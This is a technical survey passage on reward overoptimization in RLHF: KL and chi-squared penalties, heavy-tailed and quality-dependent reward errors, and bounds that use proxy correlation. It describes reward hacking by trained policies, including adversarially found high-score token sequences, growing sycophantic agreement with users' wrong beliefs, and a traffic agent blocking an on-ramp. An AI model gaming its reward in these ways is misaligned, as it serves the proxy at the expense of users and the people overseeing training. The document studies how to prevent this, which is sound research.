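Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and a tail heavier than a normal distribution's. Llama's text is the more relevant test because nobody uses random tokens as a reference policy.

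They also searched for extreme scores with an algorithm designed to find adversarial prompts, because sampling rarely turns up such scores. The best sequence scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only 0.026 points. By the formula for q_β, this sequence could get much probability only if β were below 2.6/1,340, or about 0.002. This is reassuring about this particular exploit, but the search targeted only high scores, so it may have missed high-scoring text that a policy might plausibly write. It also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

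Later measurements gave mostly similar results. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 completions for each of several partial solutions to competition mathematics problems and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. The bulk of the score distribution was often irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

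This can stop being true as training changes the policy. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by searching directly over token sequences, which can produce nonsense with very high scores. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail during training, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Because the attack was deliberate and the reward model never saw the prompt, the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would do the same. Still, a normal-looking sample from the reference policy does not guarantee that the scores found by optimization will also look normal.

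Tail shape is also hard to estimate. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the *tail index*, which is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential or normal ones. Zhou used toxicity scores rather than rewards, but the statistical problems are the same. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the estimated indices of two conditions differed by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 gave estimated indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails, but these fell to about zero or below when Zhou removed the bounds with a logit transformation. By Zhou's formula, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 requires at least 1,570 observations in each condition beyond the threshold where the tail begins, or about 31,000 samples if that threshold is the 95th percentile.

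More samples would make these estimates more precise, but they can't rule out a problem beyond the range they cover. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for best-of-n, where a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so no finite pool of answers can show that selection from a larger pool is safe.

### Errors that depend on quality

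Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, which should not happen if reward models are light-tailed and their errors are independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors do depend on true reward, since an answer that strongly triggers a flaw in the reward model may be worse because of it. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

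Overoptimization can occur when the error depends on the true reward, even if every error is normal with mean zero. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are good, with true reward 1, and half are bad, with true reward −1. The error has standard deviation 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones, perhaps because the reward model was trained on fewer bad answers. An answer with a proxy score of 3 is then twice as likely to be good as bad, but one with a score of 5 is about 17 times as likely to be bad as good, because a good answer needs an error of four standard deviations to score 5 and a bad one needs only three.

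Under q_β, the odds of a good answer against a bad one are exp(2/β − 3/(2β²)), where 2 is the difference in true reward and 3 is the difference in error variance. These odds peak at β = 1.5, where the policy is 0.5 nats from the reference and 66% of its answers are good. At β = 0.75, or 2.2 nats, the policy is no better than the reference, and at any smaller β it is worse. A moderate penalty is best here, even though neither error has a heavy tail.

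Gui and colleagues prove the general result for best-of-n. If the error is normal and its spread depends on the true reward, then as n grows, the selected answer's true reward approaches the level where scores are noisiest. When that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where true reward clearly declined, the proxy still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

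It also isn't enough for the proxy to be unbiased at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal, and the error has mean zero and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from answers in that noisy range. Kwa and colleagues say that expected true reward approaches 0 as the proxy score rises. The limit is actually 1, because among equally noisy answers, the better ones are more likely to reach a very high score. Their conclusion still holds, since expected true reward stops growing even though true reward has no upper limit.

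Correlation between the true reward and the error isn't enough to make the true reward rise and then fall. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes the case where the two are jointly normal and correlated. If the true reward has the larger variance, it keeps rising with the proxy, whatever the correlation. If the error has the larger variance and a strong enough negative correlation with the true reward, the true reward falls from the start as the proxy rises. The rise and fall in the experiments must therefore come from something the joint normal model leaves out, such as unequal noise or a flaw that appears only at high scores.

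When the reward's error is heavy-tailed, dependence between the error and the true reward can make optimizing the proxy harmful rather than just useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished these two outcomes and tied the difference to the tail of the error. If heavy-tailed error is independent of the true reward, the true reward of very high-scoring answers returns to its average. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where large errors tend to accompany low true rewards, and the true reward of those answers falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail weight alone does not determine how much harm an error does.

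A more ordinary reason to expect dependence is that quality and exploitation can compete for the same limited resources. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on proxies that omit something valuable. If an answer has a length limit, for example, including more of whatever the reward model overrates leaves less room for substance. This trade-off may be invisible among ordinary answers and become severe only under strong optimization.

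Gui and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in public data, using 32 answers per prompt from each of four models. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In six of the 65 combinations, all on a programming task, answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs with a Starling 7B reward model lowered the rate of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. Kwa and colleagues had found light tails in the scores of a Starling model of the same size, which suggests that the tail of the scores is a poor guide to this risk.

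A direct comparison by Gui and colleagues supports that. They tested three predictors of which combinations would benefit from a smaller n, and scored each by how often it ranked a combination that would benefit above one that would not. True reward among the top-scoring answers achieved 98% and ordinary ranking accuracy 97%. The spread of the scores in the upper tail achieved 36%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Of the three, only the spread can be measured without answers whose true rewards are known.

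In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust caution for each prompt using only the scores, and report better results than methods with a fixed level of caution. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they use "heavy-tailed" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum, which differs from the property in the theorems above. The score distribution may still help decide how cautiously to select, but it can't establish that the high scores are accurate.

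### Bounded rewards

A reward with a maximum can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and neither can the scores of a language model with a finite number of possible outputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range. Many automatic checkers award only 0 or 1, so the extreme scores in the proof cannot occur. If scores span a range of width w, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy's expected score can differ from the reference policy's by at most w√(KL/2). For a pass-or-fail reward, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can therefore change the pass rate by at most 10 percentage points.

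This limit becomes useless at 2 nats, where it allows the pass rate to go from 0 to 1. A bounded reward prevents a policy from making unlimited gains while barely diverging from the reference, but ordinary overoptimization can still occur, including through rare answers that the proxy overrates. Clipping an unbounded reward has the same benefit but can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is heavy-tailed. Clipping its profits would remove its incentive to account for the full size of the largest gains and losses.

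Gui and colleagues examine what happens when the true reward is bounded but an independent error is not. As n grows, best-of-n approaches one of three limits:

- With normal error, it approaches the highest possible true reward.
- With Laplace error, whose tail shrinks like exp(−x/b), true reward levels off. The plateau equals the expected true reward of a policy trained on the exact reward with β = b.
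- With heavy-tailed error, true reward returns to the reference policy's average, so if selection helps at first, some finite n is best.

In practice, n may have to be very large before these limits apply. In simulations up to n = 512, true reward clearly declined when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. This happened at every tested correlation between proxy and true reward, though a higher correlation made the decline later and milder. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the error is still technically heavy-tailed but close to normal, true reward was still rising at n = 512.

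## Which reward errors does a given penalty protect against?

The cases above show how a KL penalty affects different kinds of reward error. The analysis can also start from the penalty, because for every β there is a definite set of reward errors for which penalized training gives the best worst-case result. A designer who chooses β is therefore guessing, knowingly or not, how wrong the proxy could be.

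### The training objective as a worst case

Let Δ(y) be the reward error of answer y, so that its true reward is R(y) − Δ(y). Imagine an adversary who sees the policy q and then chooses the errors to make expected true reward as low as possible. An unrestricted adversary could make every answer terrible, so suppose the errors have to satisfy

Σ p(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

In words, the average of exp(Δ/β) over reference answers is at most 1. Four steps show how much damage the adversary can do:

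1. Expected true reward is E_q[R] − E_q[Δ], so the adversary wants E_q[Δ] to be as large as possible.
2. The rearrangement that produced q_β works for any function of the answer. With Δ in place of R, it gives E_q[Δ] − β KL(q‖p) = β log Z_Δ − β KL(q‖q_Δ). Here Z_Δ is the sum in the constraint, and q_Δ is the policy that would result from training on the error alone.
3. The constraint makes log Z_Δ at most zero, and a KL divergence is never negative. So E_q[Δ] is at most β KL(q‖p).
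4. The adversary reaches this limit with Δ(y) = β log[q(y)/p(y)]. Then p(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) equals q(y), which sums to 1, and E_q[Δ] is exactly β KL(q‖p).

The lowest expected true reward the adversary can force is therefore E_q[R] − β KL(q‖p), which is the training objective. Since this holds for every q, the policy that maximizes the objective also maximizes the worst-case expected true reward.

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, described the same game, except that the adversary can lower rewards by any amount and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the result to other regularizers. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derived the set of reward errors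 that the KL penalty and a wider family of divergences protect against.

### Which errors are in the set

Step 2 lets us test whether an error belongs to the set by training a policy with the error alone as the reward and the same β. If even the best such policy can't achieve a positive penalized score, the error is in the set.

The set of reward errors that the penalty protects against grows with β. When β is very large, the constraint requires little more than that the error average zero or less over reference answers, so large overestimates are allowed if underestimates offset them. As β approaches zero, the constraint allows no overestimates at all. If the error has a heavy upper tail, the average of exp(Δ/β) is infinite for every β, so no β protects against it.

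An error that only overrates answers is never in the set, because it makes the average exceed 1. This is less restrictive than it looks, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the trained policy. Any error with a finite average fits after subtracting

c = β log E_p[exp(Δ/β)],

where E_p is the average over reference answers. The guarantee then weakens by c: expected true reward is at least the penalized score minus c. The table applies this to the earlier example with three answers, where the proxy overrates the long answer by 4.

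| β | Penalized score | Allowance c | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.178 | 0.124 | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.429 | −0.132 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.861 | 1.714 | −0.852 | −0.602 |

The guarantee holds in every row, but it is loose. At β = 2 and β = 3, training raises the expected true reward above the reference policy's 0.080, but the guaranteed values are below 0.080.

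Even for errors inside the set, the guarantee doesn't mean that training will improve on the reference. The proxy may badly underrate ordinary answers, in which case the reference policy was better than its score suggested. Subtracting the reference policy's own expected true reward gives a lower bound on the improvement. For large β, this bound is approximately

(variance of the proxy − variance of the error) / (2β),

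with both variances taken over reference answers. Light training is therefore certain to help if the error varies less than the proxy does. For independent Gaussian error, the bound is σ_V²/(2β), exactly half of the actual gain. The other half is the price of a guarantee that doesn't assume independence.

### The worst case

The adversary's best choice, β log[q(y)/p(y)], is largest for the answers whose probability training has increased by the largest factor. For the optimal policy, it equals R(y) − β log Z by the formula for q_β. Subtracting this from the proxy reward R(y) leaves β log Z for every answer.

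In the three-answer example at β = 1, the worst-case errors are −0.30 for the ordinary answer, 0.70 for the good one and 2.70 for the long one. Subtracting these from the proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3 gives all three answers a true reward of 0.30, so the policy gains nothing by changing its probabilities. Ortega and Lee point out that this indifference is a defining property of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

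So the worst case that a KL penalty prepares for is a proxy that is useless for ranking answers because every difference in its reward is an error, not a proxy that ranks answers backwards. In the example, the long answer is actually the worst of the three, and its error of 4 is larger than the 2.70 the adversary chose.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world. An agent gets 5 points for reaching a reward pill, loses 1 point for stepping into water and gets nothing otherwise. They trained it with three strengths of regularization toward a uniform reference policy, then colored each move by its worst-case change in reward. In the square just left of the goal, under the two stronger settings, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down toward the water. The constraint allows the adversary to lower the reward for some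 moves only if it raises the reward for others.

With the weakest regularization, the agent almost always takes the best move and the adversary can do little. The strongest regularization protects against a much more powerful adversary but lowers the regularized objective. Brekelmans and colleagues also confirmed that training had found the optimum by checking that, after the adversary's changes, the moves available in each square had equal value, counting future rewards.

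### What a choice of β assumes

Under the duality, choosing β amounts to claiming that a certain set of reward errors is plausible. The derivation uses no evidence about the proxy, so it can't show whether that claim is true. Robust optimization offers ways to choose the size of the set, but they need information from outside the derivation.

The shape of the set is also an assumption. A KL penalty allows for large errors on rare answers but only small ones on common answers, because the constraint can hold only if no single answer is overrated by more than β log(1/p(y)). At β = 1, that limit is 0.7 points for an answer that the reference policy gives half the time and 9.2 points for one that it gives once in 10,000.

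It seems reasonable to assume that a learned reward model is less accurate on answers that are rare under the reference policy, because it has usually been trained on few of them. The assumption is less reasonable when the proxy is wrong about something common. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, for example, the labelers overrated copying, which was common. The penalty also discourages rare answers whether or not the reward model scores them accurately.

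*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same duality to uncertainty about each answer's score, and notes that the coefficient for this robustness need not equal the policy's β. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" and recommends correcting the reward itself. The duality partly answers this criticism, since penalized training does optimize against a corrected reward. But that correction depends only on how far the policy has moved, not on where the proxy is wrong.

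A given policy doesn't imply a unique set of reward errors that it protects against. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward a uniform policy differ only by a constant, so they train the same policy, but Brekelmans and colleagues show that this constant changes the set. They use this to explain an odd conclusion in earlier work by Eysenbach and Levine, that stronger regularization might make a policy less robust. With the KL penalty, stronger regularization always enlarges the set.

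### A rule for rare flaws

Suppose a flaw affects a group of answers with total reference probability ε. The proxy overrates all of them by Δ, and they would otherwise score the same as everything else. Under q_β, the odds of a flawed answer are

[ε/(1 − ε)] · exp(Δ/β).

Flawed answers become the majority when these odds exceed 1, which happens once β falls below Δ/ln((1 − ε)/ε). For a rare flaw, this is approximately

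β = Δ/ln(1/ε).

This agrees with the limit above. Flawed answers dominate the policy's output once their error exceeds roughly β ln(1/ε), the largest error the set allows for answers that rare. Dandapanthula and colleagues use the same threshold in their analysis of rare bad outputs.

With ε = 0.0001 and Δ = 5, the threshold is 5/9.21, or about 0.54. The figures below are calculated from the formula for q_β, not measured in a training run.

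| β | Flawed share, ε = 0.0001 | KL (nats), ε = 0.0001 | Flawed share, ε = 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.002 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 0.015% |
| 0.75 | 7.3% | 0.41 | 0.08% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 2.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 5.7 | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 8.7 | 21% |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 leaves the flaw uncommon, but lowering it to 0.5 makes the flaw the policy's usual behavior. A designer who lowers β in large steps and checks a few outputs each time could easily miss this abrupt change.

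A flaw's rarity gives only limited protection because the threshold depends on it logarithmically. Making the flaw 100 times rarer lowers the threshold only from 0.54 to 0.36, while halving the error halves the threshold. Finding and correcting 90% of the flawed answers divides ε by 10, which lowers the threshold only to 0.43, because the policy can still concentrate on the remaining 10%.

For severe harms, keeping flawed answers below a majority of outputs is far too lenient a standard. At β = 1, they make up only 1.5% of outputs, but that is almost 150 times their original rate. Keeping them below 0.1% would take a β of about 2.2, four times the takeover threshold.

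If the flawed answers' true reward is lower than the rest by L, their lead in proxy reward is Δ − L, which replaces Δ in the formula. With a larger L, they dominate the policy's outputs only at a lower β, but they do more damage when they do.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested a much more common flaw, which spread in a similar way. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed a wrong belief, choosing between the correct answer and the user's. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and this rose to 37.7% under the exact optimal policy at β = 0.25. A judge that scored every wrong answer about 0.7 points above the correct one would have produced the same increase.

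The rule needs a change for pass-or-fail checkers, because wrong answers that pass get the same reward as correct ones, so the ratio between the two stays the same as under the reference policy. Wrong answers that pass can therefore become the majority only on prompts where the reference policy gives them more often than correct answers.

Training can depart from this. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, without a KL penalty, using a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. At the start, wrong answers held an average of 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers. This share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same one, it ended at 16.0%, which is within the noise of the starting value, but tripling the step size raised it by about 60 percentage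 points. All the problems share the model's parameters, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem also makes it more likely on the others, while problems that reject that answer make it less likely.

### Other penalties protect against other errors

The test of training a policy on the error alone also works for other convex penalties. Penalties differ in how strongly they penalize making a rare answer common, so they protect against different errors.

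*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies penalties of the form β E_p[f(q/p)], where f is convex and q/p is the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The KL penalty has f(x) = x log x. The paper argues that KL can be too weak when sparse data forces the reward model to extrapolate, and describes a stronger penalty that adds a chi-squared term, (x − 1)², to KL's f. The table applies four penalties of this form to the same rare flaw, with Δ = 5. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

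| Penalty | Approximate takeover threshold | β when ε = 0.0001 | β when ε = 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | Δ | 5 | 5 |
| Reversed KL, KL(p‖q) | Δ/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| KL(q‖p) | Δ/ln(1/ε) | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| KL plus chi-squared | Δ·ε | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |

The penalties measure distance on different scales, so the same β doesn't impose the same caution in each row. The more useful comparison is how each threshold changes with ε. Under total variation or reversed KL, the flaw's rarity gives almost no protection. Under KL plus chi-squared, a flaw that is 100 times rarer needs 100 times the optimization pressure to take over. This comparison covers only rare flaws, and Wu and colleagues cite work in which reversed KL reduced problems with unfamiliar outputs in diffusion models, which build an output by gradually removing noise.

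The added protection also limits rare answers that really are better. At β = 0.5, KL plus chi-squared holds the one-in-10,000 flaw to about 0.05% of outputs, compared with 69% under KL alone. It would hold an equally rare answer that really was 5 points better to the same 0.05%.

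## How strong should the penalty be if the proxy's correlation with the true reward is known?

The set of errors that a KL penalty guards against depends only on β and the reference policy, not on any measurement of the proxy. But a designer who can grade some reference outputs can measure the correlation r between proxy reward and true reward over those outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses r to derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound gives a formula for the strength of a penalty based on chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, rather than KL divergence.

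They call a reward a correlated proxy if r is positive, and say reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes rewards unrelated to the goal and training that merely achieves less than it might have.

### A bound that uses the correlation

The *chi-squared divergence* of the trained policy q from the reference policy p is

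χ² = Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1]².

The χ² divergence is the average squared relative change in an answer's probability, over answers drawn from the reference. A policy that always gives an answer of reference probability 0.01 has a χ² of 99, and one that always gives an answer of probability 0.0001 has a χ² of 9,999. Their KL divergences are 4.6 and 9.2 nats. A χ² penalty is therefore far larger than a KL penalty when a policy makes very rare answers common.

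Let σ_R and σ_V be the standard deviations of the proxy reward R and the true reward V over reference answers, and let g be the rise in expected proxy reward, divided by σ_R. The theorem is

(rise in expected true reward)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [g − √(1−r²) · √χ²].

The proof takes four steps:

1. Standardize both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 over reference answers, and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².
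2. Moving from p to q changes the remainder's average by the sum of (q − p) times the remainder. Write each term as √p times the remainder, multiplied by (q − p)/√p.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(1−r²) · √χ².
4. The proxy gain g therefore exceeds r times the standardized true gain by at most that amount. Rearranging gives the bound.

Maximizing the right-hand side is the same as maximizing

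E_q[R] − σ_R√(1−r²) · √χ²,

so the implied penalty weight is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1−r²), applied to the square root of chi-squared. A perfect correlation needs no penalty. The factor 1/r might seem to favor bad proxies, but g can never exceed √χ², so the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1−r²))/r times √χ². That factor is 0.63 at r = 0.9 and 0.27 at r = 0.5.

The theorem requires finite variances and a trained policy that gives only answers the reference could also give. The error can be heavy-tailed or depend on the true reward. This gives χ² an advantage over KL. The policy that gained about 10 points of proxy reward under a power-law tail has a KL of 0.15 nats but a χ² of about 100,000.

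In the three-answer example from the first section, r is about 0.40. At β = 2, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.012 in expected true reward, and the actual gain is 0.015. At β = 1, it allows a loss of up to 0.053, and the actual loss is 0.047.

Replacing KL with the theorem's chi-squared penalty changes the outcome much more. The optimal policy then gives the good answer 73% of the time, the long one 27%, and the ordinary one never. Its expected true reward is 0.46, compared with 0.095 for the best β under a KL penalty. Under chi-squared, an answer's probability grows linearly with its proxy reward until other answers reach zero probability, whereas under KL it grows exponentially. This example favors chi-squared because the overrated answer is also the rarest.

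### Tasks with many steps

When an agent acts over many steps, its actions affect which situations it meets later. Its *occupancy measure* is the share of time it spends in each combination of situation and action, with less weight on later steps. Laidlaw and colleagues state their theorem for occupancy measures, and the same proof works when q and p are the occupancy measures of the two policies.

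Penalizing the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over steps, is easier, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this cannot give a similar guarantee in general with any of a wide family of divergences. In their counterexample, the true reward is high and the proxy is low in one situation, and the reverse is true in another. At each step, the agent has a small chance of moving from the first situation to the second, and it never returns.

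Suppose this chance is 0.001 under the reference policy, the discount horizon is about 1,000 steps, and the trained policy doubles the chance to 0.002. The two action distributions differ by only 0.0004 nats, but a third of the time the agent spent in the good situation is now spent in the bad one. If the horizon grows and the chance shrinks in proportion, the divergence approaches zero, but the fraction of time shifted stays at a third.

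The example depends on averaging the divergence over the steps. If the designer sums it instead, the larger number of steps makes up for the smaller divergence in each. RLHF usually does sum over the tokens of an answer, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that for a language model writing text this KL divergence equals the one between occupancy measures, because nothing random happens between tokens and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They expect the two to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

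### The worst true reward with a given correlation

The bound above is safe but usually lower than the real worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found the exact worst case in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and a fixed mean and spread over reference outputs, and train the policy against the worst of them.

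Their derivation uses Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route. Any such true reward, once standardized, is r times the standardized proxy plus √(1−r²) times some quantity W that has variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy. The first part rises by r·g. To see what can happen to the second, split the relative change in probability, q/p − 1, into a part proportional to the standardized proxy and a remainder. The proportional part has no effect on the average of W. The remainder has variance χ² − g², and the worst W is the one that runs exactly opposite to it. So

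worst-case true gain/σ_V = r·g − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − g²).

Dividing by r gives an objective like the earlier one, with weight √(1−r²)/r on a corrected penalty √(χ² − g²). The weights below are in units of σ_R.

| r | Laidlaw and colleagues: weight on √χ² | Liu and colleagues: weight on √(χ² − g²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 |

The correction removes the penalty for changes to the policy that are proportional to the proxy reward. Suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + t·z, where z is the answer's standardized proxy reward. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, the average true reward rises by exactly r·t standard deviations, however the errors are distributed. This works only if t is small enough that no probability becomes negative.

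In the three-answer example, this worst case equals the actual result at every β, because only two possible true rewards have the right correlation, mean and spread, and the actual one happens to be the worse of the two.

### How far do the bounds let a policy move?

The usual KL-penalized policy makes this concrete. Suppose the proxy is normally distributed over reference answers. Penalized training then shifts it by s standard deviations, where s = σ_R/β. The KL divergence is s²/2 and χ² is exp(s²) − 1, so the first bound becomes

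(1/r) · [s − √(1−r²) · √(exp(s²) − 1)].

It rises and then falls, because the exponential overtakes s. The best shift is about 1.07 for r = 0.9 and about 0.44 for r = 0.5. Gains in the table are in standard deviations of the true reward.

| r | Best β (in units of σ_R) | KL there (nats) | Guaranteed gain | KL at which the guarantee reaches zero | Best KL, exact worst case | Guaranteed gain, exact worst case |
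| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 1.4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The two methods recommend nearly the same distance, even though their weights differ by a factor of two at r = 0.5. Both are very cautious. If the error were normally distributed and independent of the true reward, true reward would keep rising forever, and at the best point for r = 0.9 the actual gain would be 0.96, twice the guaranteed gain.

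Real training runs usually go much further. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 and 10 nats. At 6 nats with r = 0.9, the first bound allows a loss of about 190 standard deviations, which is too loose to be useful. It guarantees a gain at that distance only if r exceeds 0.99996. The theorem therefore can't justify ordinary RLHF. When such runs succeed, it is because their reward errors are much less harmful than the worst case with the same correlation.

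The same theorem guarantees much larger gains for best-of-n sampling than the table shows for a KL-penalized policy. The χ² of best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which grows only in proportion to n because selection never makes any answer more than n times as likely. With a normal proxy, the best n is 9 for r = 0.9, 4 for r = 0.7 and 3 for r = 0.5, and the guaranteed gains are 0.71, 0.31 and 0.14 standard deviations. At r = 0.9, the best n gives a KL divergence of 1.3 nats, more than twice the best distance for the KL-penalized policy. KL divergence alone therefore doesn't determine how safe a policy is, even when r is known.

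### The correlation describes the starting point

r is an average over what the reference policy does, and a trained policy may do something else. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward favors short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two agree well over ordinary human driving. A policy trained on speed alone parks a car on the on-ramp, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind it wait forever. Human drivers almost never do this, so it had almost no effect on r. In all five of their tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and the correlation broke down under unrestrained optimization.

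Optimizing a proxy can sharply lower true reward even when r is very high. Suppose true reward under the reference policy is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy matches it exactly, except on one answer in 10,000. For these rare answers, true reward is shifted down by 5 points and the proxy score is shifted up by 5. The correlation is still 0.995. With a KL penalty at β = 0.5, the rare answers make up 69% of outputs, and expected true reward falls from roughly zero to about −1.4.

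The theorem accounts for this, because the policy's χ² is very large and the weight at r = 0.995 is still 0.1σ_R. But the designer has to know that r is 0.995. A sample of 1,000 reference answers has a 90% chance of containing no example of the flaw, in which case the estimated correlation is 1, which implies no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 0.9 if the reward model's mean squared error on reference outputs is a tenth of the true reward's variance.

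Pooling prompts can also inflate r. If some prompts are easy and both rewards score them highly, the correlation may be strong even though the proxy ranks answers to the same prompt no better than chance. Training can change only the answers. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which no policy can raise their bound above zero, even though some policy improves both rewards. In these cases, part of the proxy's variation comes from starting situations that the policy can't influence. For a single prompt and a policy free to take any form, some improvement is guaranteed when r is positive.

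### What happened in experiments

For their RLHF test, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The figures are medians over five runs at the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Training | True reward |
| --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
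| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

The difference between the two penalties is small, about half the standard deviation across the KL runs. Chi-squared had a clearer advantage in reliability. It beat the reference at five consecutive coefficients spanning a factor of 100, while KL beat it at only two, about a factor of three apart. When GPT-4o mini compared the outputs with the reference's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The median KL run won 51.5% of the time, but the worst won only 12%.

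Two features of the experiment limit its value as a test of the formula. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a real designer could not do. They also penalized χ² rather than its square root in the RLHF runs, so the coefficients aren't the weights in the theorem.

The glucose task is a better test of occupancy measures. A policy controls insulin for a simulated diabetes patient, with health risk as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy. The reference policy scored −72.6 (all scores are in thousands), training without a penalty scored −599, and training on the true reward scored −43.4. Penalties on action probabilities scored −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with chi-squared, so neither improved on the reference. Penalties on the occupancy measure scored −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. Penalizing the occupancy measure instead of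 action probabilities therefore mattered far more than the choice of divergence. In a pandemic simulation, KL on the occupancy measure did better than chi-squared. In the traffic task, the action penalties worked nearly as well as the occupancy penalties.

Occupancy measures are hard to compute, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio q/p with a second network trained to tell the trained policy's behavior from the reference's. In the glucose, traffic and gridworld tasks, the best weight on the chi-squared penalty over situations and actions was 0.2σ_R, which is the weight the formula gives at r = 0.98.

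Liu and colleagues reran these tasks with their own method and a more thoroughly trained network for the ratio. They measured the worst-case return at an assumed r, in standard deviations of the true reward relative to the reference policy. The earlier method and theirs respectively got −27.5 and −1.7 on glucose (r = 0.9), −1.84 and −0.10 on RLHF (r = 0.4), and about −19,600 and −268 on traffic (r = 0.3).

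These are large improvements, but all the figures are negative, and the reference policy scores exactly zero on this measure. A designer who cared only about the worst case should therefore not have trained. Training also did not find the best policy for its own objective, since that policy would score at least zero. True reward usually improved, however. On RLHF it rose from 15.97 to 16.32 with the max-min method, 16.51 with the earlier method, and 16.12 with an ensemble of reward models.

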